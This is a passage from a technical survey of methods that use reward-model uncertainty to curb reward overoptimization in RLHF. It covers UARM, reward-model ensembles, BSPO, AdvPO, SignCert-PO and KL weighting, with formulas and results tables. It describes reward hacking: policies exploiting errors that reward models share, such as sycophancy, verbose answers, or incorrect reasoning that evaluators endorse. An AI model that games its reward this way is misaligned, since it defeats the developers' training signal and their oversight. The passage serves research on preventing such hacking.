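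*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its method, UARM, trains a network to predict quantiles of the rating a response would receive, such as the values below which 10% or 20% of ratings fall. The median serves as the reward. UARM also gives each response an interval meant to contain its rating. It uses conformal calibration to set these intervals, with 20% of the training data held out for this purpose. For each held-out response, it takes the narrowest gap between adjacent quantiles, then the narrowest block of two adjacent gaps, and so on until the block contains the actual rating. It then finds the number of gaps that is enough for 90% of these responses, and the interval for a new response is the narrowest block of that many gaps. If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out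 ones, their intervals contain the true rating at least 90% of the time on average.

Scoring takes a single pass through the network, but the rate is an average and can vary widely between prompts. An overall rate of 90% could be 95% on common questions and 20% on legal ones. Pan and colleagues prove that the rate also holds for nearly all individual responses as the calibration set grows, provided that the predicted quantiles become accurate everywhere, which is doubtful where data are thin. The width of the intervals also reflects how much raters disagree, whereas coverage-weighted anchoring needs a measure of how much data there is. If thousands of people disagree about how runny an egg should be, the interval stays wide however many more ratings arrive, yet it may be narrow on a question that nobody has rated.

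UARM uses the intervals to change GRPO's advantages. It converts each interval into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, subtracts the average of these from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the signal variance $\hat V$, and sets

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\hat V}{\hat V+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\hat V}},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward. The first factor is the one that shrank doubtful rewards in the Gaussian model. If the noise is the same for every response to a prompt, the effective penalty coefficient is $\beta\sqrt{\hat V}(1+\sigma^2/\hat V)$. For prompts A and B of the earlier example, where $V=1$, correct noise estimates would therefore give the best coefficients, 1.25 and 5.

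UARM's noise estimates have two faults. First, UARM divides the interval's full width by $z$, the normal quantile for the chosen coverage, but for normally distributed errors the width is $2z$ standard deviations, so the estimated variance is four times too large. On A the effective coefficient would double to 2.5, and on B the estimated signal would be close to zero, so the reward would barely affect the policy. The second and more serious fault is that UARM treats the spread of people's ratings as error in the predicted median. A reward model can predict the median precisely even when people disagree widely, and subtracting their disagreement from the variance of its scores then removes real signal.

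UARM also leaves the group average unweighted. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a verbose response that scores 20 and a helpful one that scores 8, in a group of four with an average score of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the verbose response and 1 for the others, UARM's formula gives 0.40 and −0.22. This greatly reduces the verbose response's undeserved advantage but pushes the policy away from the helpful response more strongly.

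The experiments test only the reward model. The table gives each method's $R^2$ on the half of the test responses for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best competitor | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
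| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, but each method made its own predictions, so part of UARM's lead may come from better predictions rather than a better choice of responses. Pan and colleagues report no GRPO training runs, so the claim that UARM reduces overoptimization remains untested.

### Errors that every model shares

Agreement among reward models is weak evidence when they have learned from the same data. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the 770-million-parameter models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than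 half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more and tended to overrate one another's choices.

Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs resisted overoptimization better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality produced ones that were too long. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

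*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal errors that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models each add two points for bullet points. They would give the same scores if they were unbiased and bullet points really made answers two points better. Disagreement depends only on the parts of the errors that differ between models, so finding a shared error takes outside evidence about quality.

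Afrin and Shihab also measured how much independent information an ensemble contains. If the errors of $J$ models have an average correlation $\rho$, the error in their average score is as large as that of

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For four judges, they found a value of about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the others.

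A further test on school mathematics problems used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. Averaging the five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Penalising disagreement or taking the lowest score did no better than the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could have missed modest differences.

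Training against several evaluators has the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned mathematics from other models' judgments of its solutions. An ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, but after an initial improvement, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned incorrect reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the best attainable true reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but the evaluators in this experiment were biased.

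A coefficient that depends on disagreement would be low in such cases, so the policy could exploit the shared error. The feature-based measure can do better when models agree only because they extrapolate in the same way, since it depends on distance from the labelled data rather than on the scores. It gives no protection where the labels themselves are biased, as with sycophancy. Outside checks can expose a biased score, but a general guarantee needs many of them. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the remaining error was not useful with 80 pairs of responses, and they estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000.

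### One value per prompt

The coefficient $\beta(x)$ needs a single value for each prompt, while most of these methods estimate uncertainty for each response. One solution, which follows from the Gaussian model, is to sample responses from the reference policy, score them with several reward models and calculate the average correlation $c(x)$ between the models' scores on that prompt. Different zero points don't affect a correlation. If each model's score is the true reward plus an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, then

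$$c(x)=\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta(x)=\beta_0\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\Big)=\frac{\beta_0}{c(x)}.$$

For training on a single model's scores, the coefficient is $\beta_0/c(x)$. A correlation of 0.8 gives $1.25\beta_0$ and a correlation of 0.2 gives $5\beta_0$, the best coefficients for A and B. Averaging the scores of $K$ models divides the independent noise by $K$ and lowers the coefficient to $\beta_0[1+(1/c(x)-1)/K]$. Both formulas treat errors shared by the models as true reward, so they make the constraint too weak where these errors occur.

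The estimate needs many samples. With 16 responses and two reward models, a correlation of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the estimate could easily be zero or negative. The formula would then give an infinite or meaningless coefficient, so a developer would have to set a minimum correlation or pool similar prompts.

Averaging can also hide the responses that matter most. Suppose one response in a thousand has an error variance of 100 and the rest have 0.1. The average is only about 0.2, but training may move most of the policy's probability to the rare response if the reward model overrates it. Averaging over samples from the current policy would give that response more weight as it became more common, but the developer would have to keep recalculating the coefficient.

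An estimate can be accurate across prompts without being accurate across responses to the same prompt. In reasoning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores that were well calibrated overall often failed to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Such scores might still work for setting $\beta(x)$, which needs to distinguish one prompt from another, but they would be poor for shrinking the rewards of individual responses.

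### Calibration as the policy moves

Calibration before training is weak evidence that the intervals will be accurate for the responses the policy produces later. Suppose UARM's intervals contain the true rating 90% of the time on the calibration data. Long, heavily formatted responses make up 2% of those data, and only 20% of their intervals contain the true rating. If training makes such responses half of the policy's output, the overall rate falls to 56%, although neither the reward model nor the intervals have changed. Pan and colleagues list this kind of shift among UARM's limitations.

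Ensembles can give some warning of poor coverage. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more about the policy's responses as training went on, especially with a weak penalty. A coefficient recalculated from current responses could rise with this disagreement, unlike one fixed at the start, but it would still not account for errors that all the models share.

Optimising against a score also favours responses that the score overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors in the scores are normally distributed and average zero over all responses, the highest-scoring of 32 responses can be overrated by up to 2.6 standard deviations on average. An interval that is accurate for a typical response can therefore be too narrow for the chosen one. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same conditions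 after each step. The extension excludes training in which the policy changes along with its responses.

New labels on the policy's current responses, like those Ziegler and colleagues collected throughout training, can restore calibration for a time, but each later update moves the policy away from those labels again. The new labels would also show whether responses with low estimated uncertainty are more reliable, which comparisons on a fixed benchmark cannot establish.

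## Lowering rewards the data do not support

A developer who can estimate the reward model's uncertainty can keep the penalty coefficient $\beta$ the same for every prompt and lower the scores of responses that the reward model can't judge reliably. This is the main alternative to varying $\beta$. Whether it works like tighter anchoring depends on what the developer subtracts from the scores.

### Why a prompt-level discount has no effect

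Suppose the developer subtracts $\lambda u(x)$ from every score, where $u(x)$ is high on prompts with little preference data. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda u(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda u(x)/\beta}}.$$

The last factor is the same in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The policy moves as far on the grazing-licence question as it did before, no matter how large $\lambda$ is.

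The cancellation holds even if training doesn't reach the optimum. Training prompts come from a fixed distribution, so the subtraction lowers the objective by the same amount, $\lambda\,\mathbb E[u(x)]$, for every policy, including those that a network with shared weights can represent. GRPO removes the term explicitly when it subtracts the group's average reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so the subtraction doesn't change which one it picks.

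Subtraction can therefore have an effect only when responses to the same prompt differ in uncertainty. But a developer usually needs to know how uncertain the difference in their rewards is. That is why subtracting 0.8 from both of the licence answers, scored at 1 and 0, had no effect earlier, even though the lower-scored answer could easily have been the better one.

### One formula for several ensemble rules

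Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an amount to subtract from each response's score. They replace the score with a probability distribution $p$ over the rewards the response might deserve. An imaginary adversary may swap $p$ for a worse distribution $Q$, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

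$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The solution follows the same steps as the earlier proof of the optimal policy. Let $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. Taking logarithms and substituting for $r$ gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is zero when $Q=Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so

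$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$ and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. The first has $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=2$, and the second has $\mu=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$. If rewards are set to the means, the optimal policy favours the first by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1. The effective rewards are $2-2=0$ and $1.5-0.125=1.375$, so with these the optimal policy favours the second by $e^{1.375}$, or about 4 to 1.

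If the means are right, that reversal lowers the average reward. The plain policy gives the first response 62% of the time and averages 1.81, while the cautious one gives it 20% of the time and averages 1.60. The objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who wanted only the highest expected true reward, less the KL penalty, would use the means and ignore $\sigma$. The discount makes sense for a developer who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than gaining good ones, or who suspects that the means are too high for the unusual responses that training makes more likely.

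The formula is cautious only because it assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive it with both signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating the policy as the solution to a Bayesian inference problem. Under normal uncertainty, this version adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to the mean, and the first response is then favoured by almost 11 to 1.

The formula shows how three common ways of combining reward models are related. Coste and colleagues had earlier tested the mean of the models' scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, because the penalty on the adversary becomes too large for it to change anything. As $\beta$ falls to zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest score. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, $\tilde r$ exactly equals the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

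The variance rule can fail badly when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and the other two score it at −1, giving a mean of 2.2.

| $\beta$ | Exact $\tilde r$ | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At $\beta=1$ the variance rule is not cautious enough, because it ignores the skew of the scores. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives a value far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues point out the problem at $\beta=0.1$ but still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because a few models cannot estimate anything beyond the variance well. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

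The recommended value of $\lambda$ is also questionable. It comes from using the same $\beta$ for the policy's penalty and the adversary's penalty, a choice Hahami and colleagues make for simplicity and say is not required. At $\beta=0.05$, the rule subtracts 2.5 from the reward of a response with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 3.6 from that of a response with a standard deviation of 0.6. An ensemble of five models could not measure such a small difference in uncertainty, yet it changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 3.6 billion. Hahami and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and no training runs, so a developer who follows it should set the adversary's penalty separately.

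### Charging each response or the whole policy

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, added a discount for each response to the ordinary KL penalty. Their method, UP-RLHF, gives the policy a reward of

$$r(x,y)-\beta_2\,u(x,y),$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the scores from an ensemble of LoRA adapters. Adapters trained on the same frozen network tend to produce similar scores, so an extra training term pushes their matrices apart.

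Zhai and colleagues add a second penalty because the KL term measures distance from the supervised model, which is only a stand-in for the people and models that wrote the reward model's training data. The second penalty uses the ensemble's disagreement, which they assume is high where the data are thin. They also note that the KL penalty on a sampled response is negative when the policy makes that response less likely than the reference does, so a poor response can receive a bonus. This can happen for single samples, but the average over all responses can't be negative.

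UP-RLHF also subtracts a running average of past uncertainty from $u$, to make ensembles with different scales comparable. This does not change the best policy, because the average is the same for every response and so cancels. Zhai and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and answer questions, and reported that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in limiting overoptimization.

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a single network to output the mean and standard deviation of each response's reward. The predicted probability that labelers prefer one response to another is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the normal distributions of both rewards. Training shrinks the standard deviations if the means put the responses in the right order and widens them otherwise.

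PURM does not subtract the standard deviation itself. It measures how much the response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses seen in training:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\;e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(8s^2)},$$

where $s^2$ is the average of the two variances.

Sun and colleagues use the average overlap as the response's uncertainty and subtract ten times that average from the reward. They reason that a score is doubtful when it could easily be confused with other scores.

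But the overlap also falls when a score is merely unusual. Suppose the stored responses each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points. A response with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of 0.52 and loses only 5.2 points. The penalty widens the gap between them from 4 to 8.8, even though the higher score is much less certain. This is a serious weakness in principle, because overoptimization finds responses with unusually high scores.

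PURM nevertheless performed well in tests. It gave higher uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble of five reward models gave about the same uncertainty on all of them. Sun and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversation prompts and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its responses with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 54.7% with PURM, at step 960, and at 49.1% with an ordinary reward model, at step 640. Subtracting the overlap also worked better than subtracting the standard deviation. The win rates are peak values on the test prompts, which a developer could find only by running the same tests.

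AdvPO, which Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, charges the policy as a whole. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, AdvPO uses the preference data to construct a region of plausible reward functions, then trains the policy against a pessimistic choice from that region. The effect is easiest to see if the final-layer weights may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ in any direction. The worst error then costs the policy

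$$\epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]\big\|,$$

where $\phi$ is the reward model's feature vector. A single error has to apply to every response at once, so errors on different responses can offset each other.

In the licence example, this makes the penalty depend on uncertainty about the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose the answers have features of 1 and −1 in a direction that the data do not determine. An error of 0.8 in the weight raises one score by 0.8 and lowers the other by the same amount. A policy that gives each answer half the time has average features of zero, so its penalty is zero. Each unit of probability moved to the higher-scoring answer raises the expected score by 1 but raises the penalty by up to 1.6, so the policy stays at the reference.

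The advantage can disappear when the average covers many prompts. If all responses share a large common feature of size 10, adding 1 in the doubtful direction raises the norm only from 10 to 10.05, so the penalty barely discourages the movement. A designer could first subtract the reference policy's average features, which removes what both policies share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises a related objection that the penalty corrects all responses along one direction and so can't single out the unreliable ones. AdvPO also needs the reward model's training data, which developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have.

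### Penalising tokens that the preference data would not contain

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) replaces the sliding discount with a test that each token passes or fails. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, keep the part of the reward model's network that predicts the next token, which developers normally discard. They train it on the responses in the preference data, alongside the usual training on comparisons, to estimate the probability $q(a\mid s)$ that token $a$ would follow text $s$ in those data. BSPO treats a token as supported if this probability is above one in 10,000, and a response as supported if all its tokens are.

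The penalty enters through the value network, which PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the total reward to come from any partial response. BSPO changes the target for that prediction:

$$V_{\text{target}}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the usual target} & \text{if } q(a\mid s)>10^{-4},\\ -15 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The value of −15 is meant to be lower than any a real response could earn. An unsupported token therefore looks like the worst possible choice, and training makes it rarer. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, the policy improves at every step until it is the best of those that use only supported tokens. Once the policy stops using unsupported tokens, supported tokens have the same values as they would without BSPO. Discounting each response's score lacks this property because it also changes how responses rank within the well-covered region.

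The proof concerns the reward model's score, so it applies to true quality only if the score is accurate on supported text. Dai and colleagues tested this on responses that ordinary PPO produced during training. They paired each one with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and a larger gold model ranked the two the same way. In one run, the rankings matched for 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. The rates were 71.56% versus 62.25% in a second run and 74.81% versus 59.01% in a third.

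This evidence also matters for coverage-weighted anchoring because it shows that a measure of data coverage can predict where a reward model fails as the policy changes. But two other factors could explain the result. Unsupported responses became more common during training, and training had also selected the later responses for reward errors. Length may also contribute. If each token has a 0.2% chance of failing the test, 18% of 100-token responses will contain an unsupported token, compared with 63% of 500-token responses. PPO's responses grew close to the maximum length.

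The test also depends little on what labelers have judged. "The licence survives the sale" and "the licence ends with the sale" are both ordinary English, so both would probably pass even if no preference pair concerned licences. A language model trained on many legal texts will assign fairly high probability to the words of a legal answer. BSPO can stop a policy from drifting into strange text, but it can't detect when a fluent answer lies outside what the reward model has learned. Dai and colleagues leave prompts unlike the training prompts to later work.

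For the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained three reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on 30,000 pairs labelled by an eight-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to optimise the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising for all three reward models and ended higher than with PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the score or either of two ensemble rules. Most of those methods showed overoptimisation. BSPO also remained safe at larger KL divergences than a uniform penalty did at any of several coefficients. They conclude that the region within a fixed distance of the reference policy poorly matches the region where the reward model works.

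In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with BSPO beat the initial model 61.5% of the time after 158 steps. The policy trained on an ensemble's lowest score won 51.8% of the time, and the one trained with plain PPO won 46.8%, so plain PPO had made the model worse.

### Discounting preferences that could easily reverse

SignCert-PO, released in April 2026, works directly with the reward gap between a response and the others sampled for the same prompt. It builds on the test described earlier, which finds the smallest change $\Delta_j$ in the reward model's final-layer weights that would change the sign of a response's advantage $A_j$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turns this distance into a weight on the training update:

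$$\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j=A_j-\operatorname{sign}(A_j)\,\epsilon\,\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|.$$

The second form shows that SignCert-PO also subtracts an uncertainty term. But this term depends on how far the response's features $\phi_j$ are from the group's average $\bar\phi$, so anything common to all responses to the prompt cancels out.

The method sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of responses in each batch, between 10% and 50%, falls below it and gets negative weights. In the licence example with features of 1 and −1, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 and both distances are 0.5. At $\epsilon=0.8$, the adjusted advantages are −0.3 and 0.3, so training pushes the policy towards the answer the reward model scores lower. AdvPO would have left the policy at the reference. A weight of zero would be a more natural response to doubt, because weak evidence for one answer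 is not evidence for the other. Because the share is fixed, the method also reverses as many updates when the reward model is excellent as when it is poor.

The researchers compared SignCert-PO with the other methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The plain method is Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives win rates in percent against a reference response, with a gold model as the judge.

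| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
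| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. The most striking result is on the smallest model, where it won 60.0% of comparisons and the ensemble penalty 6.1%. BSPO won clearly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but did much worse than Dr. GRPO on both larger summary models, so its success in Dai and colleagues' experiments does not carry over to every setting. (The researchers found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own, and several results for the larger models come from a single run.)

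SignCert-PO's lead over the uniform penalty is smaller than the figures of 60.0 and 21.0 suggest. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point in training and then collapsed, while SignCert-PO's best was 62.1%. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its best point would therefore leave it only about six points behind. Much of the rest of the gain does not depend on measuring coverage. Weighting responses only by the size of their advantage, without using the features, gave a win rate of 54.3%. Retraining the reward model at intervals, to keep it accurate on the policy's changing responses, raised Dr. GRPO to 57.6%, and combining this with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

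For the smaller models, the researchers tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 with Dr. GRPO and kept the best, so those columns do compare SignCert-PO with a tuned uniform penalty. SignCert-PO won easily in two of the three and lost by a point in the third. However, one of the wins, on instructions, was against a weak baseline. The tuned Dr. GRPO run scored 26.9%, well below the 37.8% of the supervised model it started from, and a high enough coefficient would have kept it near 37.8%.

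They also varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ for both methods on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. At $\beta=0.001$, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had the higher win rate and gold reward. Discounting doubtful rewards therefore widened the range of coefficients that worked but did not remove the need for the KL penalty.

If uncertainty is the problem SignCert-PO solves, its gain should shrink as preference data accumulate. On the same model, the best SignCert-PO setting beat Dr. GRPO by 39 points with 116,000 preference pairs, by 5 points with five times as many, and by 23 points with ten times as many. With twenty times as many, it lost by 8 points. The trend is uncertain because the three larger datasets had one run each and the reward model overfitted to the largest ones.

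### Caution when choosing among samples

Discounts are simpler to test in best-of-$n$ sampling because it leaves the policy unchanged. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reverses an idea from robots and game-playing programs that explore by seeking out what they can't predict. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary responses to school mathematics problems. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each response's score.

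Up to 512 responses per problem were sampled from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Because the problems have known answers, accuracy measures true quality without a gold model. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the response chosen from 512 samples was correct. The network was trained only on problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics set, so the other two sets test it on unfamiliar and harder prompts.

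| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell as the number of samples grew. The penalty removed most of that decline. The penalty alone did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the two harder sets, where the reward model did more harm than good. Yu and colleagues used the same weighting approach on all three sets, but the right weight for the reward model on BigBench-Hard appears to be close to zero. A developer would want to detect this, but a penalty on each response can't, because the reward model is unreliable across the whole set of prompts.

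The penalty also uses no preference data. It measures how typical a response is of the language model's own output, so it is closer to anchoring to the reference policy than to measuring data coverage. An answer that the model often gives would receive a low penalty even if no labeler had judged anything like it. Some of the gain may come from favouring responses in the required format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different problem, a correct response in the required format rose from 976th place to first.

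The choice of features matters more than how accurately the small network predicts them. On GSM8K with 512 samples, a penalty based on predicting the output of a random network raised accuracy from 71.2% to at most 74.9%, while one based on the reward model's features raised it to 81.0%. A larger network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but led to slightly worse responses being selected, probably because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling in a simple linear setting, under assumptions they describe as strong.

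### Why results for ensemble penalties conflict

Of all these methods, ensemble penalties have the most conflicting results. Coste and colleagues found that they reduced overoptimization. Sun and colleagues got a best win rate of 49.1% with a single reward model. With five reward models, the best win rate was 50.3% using the lowest of the five scores, 47.8% using the variance penalty and 47.0% using the plain mean. In the SignCert-PO comparison, the ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty on all four summary models but better on both instruction models.

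The results conflict partly because the researchers measured at different times. Sun and colleagues report each method's best result during training, while the SignCert-PO comparison reports the result at the end. In Sun and colleagues' runs, all three ensemble rules peaked at step 896, compared with step 640 for the single model. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps would value that delay, but comparing only the best results doesn't capture it.

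The name "uncertainty-weighted optimization" also covers different penalties. Sun and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance in their experiments, while the SignCert-PO comparison subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. If a reward model's scores double in scale, the standard deviation doubles and the variance quadruples, so a multiplier that works for one reward model may be far too strong or too weak for another. The formula Hahami and colleagues recommend would give 0.5, the multiplier Sun and colleagues use, at $\beta=1$ and 50 at $\beta=0.01$.

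Small ensembles measure disagreement badly. With three reward models, as in the SignCert-PO comparison, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 100%. Training can exploit that error, as it exploits errors in the score, by finding responses on which the models happen to agree. One summary from the policy trained with the ensemble penalty contained the word "help" 12 times, which is consistent with the policy having found such a response, though a single example can't prove it. Replacing the three small reward models with three larger ones left the win rate at 5.9%, so the size of the models was not the cause.

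A further problem is that the zero point of the scores can differ between the models in an ensemble. Suppose one reward model scores two answers at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the exact formula gives both answers the same effective reward, so the policy stays at the reference. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores on this prompt does not change its predictions about labelers, but it changes the effective rewards to 1.57 and 0.67. The policy then favours the first answer by 2.4 to 1, almost as strongly as it would with the first model alone. The lowest-score rule would use the first model's scores exactly, and the variance penalty would favour the first answer even more strongly.

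The plain mean doesn't have this defect, because adding 3 to one model's scores raises the mean of both answers equally. That may be one reason more elaborate rules often fail to beat it, as in Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics. Eisenstein and colleagues' training penalty, which keeps the zero points close together, reduces the problem. A developer can also remove the problem during training by subtracting from each model's scores that model's average over the responses sampled for the prompt, before comparing the models. The ensemble then measures disagreement about which answers are better.

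## Weighting the constraint by reward uncertainty

A developer can use the reward model's uncertainty to set the strength of the constraint, rather than to lower doubtful scores. In their January 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend raising the KL penalty when the reward model is highly uncertain, so that the policy stays close to the supervised model, and lowering it when the reward model is confident, to allow more exploration. They compare the effect to early stopping based on confidence, and attribute the method to a 2024 paper by Cief, Tonolini, Aletras and Kazai, *Adaptive uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The survey gives no formula for the adjustment and no measurements of its effect. It also doesn't specify whether the penalty should depend on the uncertainty for each prompt or on the average over a batch. With a batch average, all prompts in the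 batch would still share one coefficient.

### Minimising the chance of ending below the reference

Deriving a formula for the adjustment requires a quantity to minimise. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), later revised with Saha as *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, proposes minimising risk. It defines risk as the probability that the trained policy has a lower average true reward than the reference policy. SPIBB's safety criterion limits the same probability but tolerates a small loss.

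The scores $\hat R$ are modelled as the true rewards $r^*$ plus normally distributed errors with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The errors vary from one trained reward model to another, so the same procedure may produce a good policy with one reward model and a bad one with the next. The trust region consists of the policies that satisfy

$$(\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top\,\Sigma\,(\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varepsilon.$$

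If the errors are independent, the left side is the sum of squared changes in probability, each multiplied by the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of that response's score. Soft-SPIBB's budget is similar, but it sums absolute changes and weights them by errors derived from counts. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, for small updates, weighting a quadratic trust region by $\Sigma$ minimises the risk.

An update is small if no response's probability reaches zero. The only other condition is then that the changes on each prompt sum to zero, and the policy with the highest estimated reward moves each probability in proportion to

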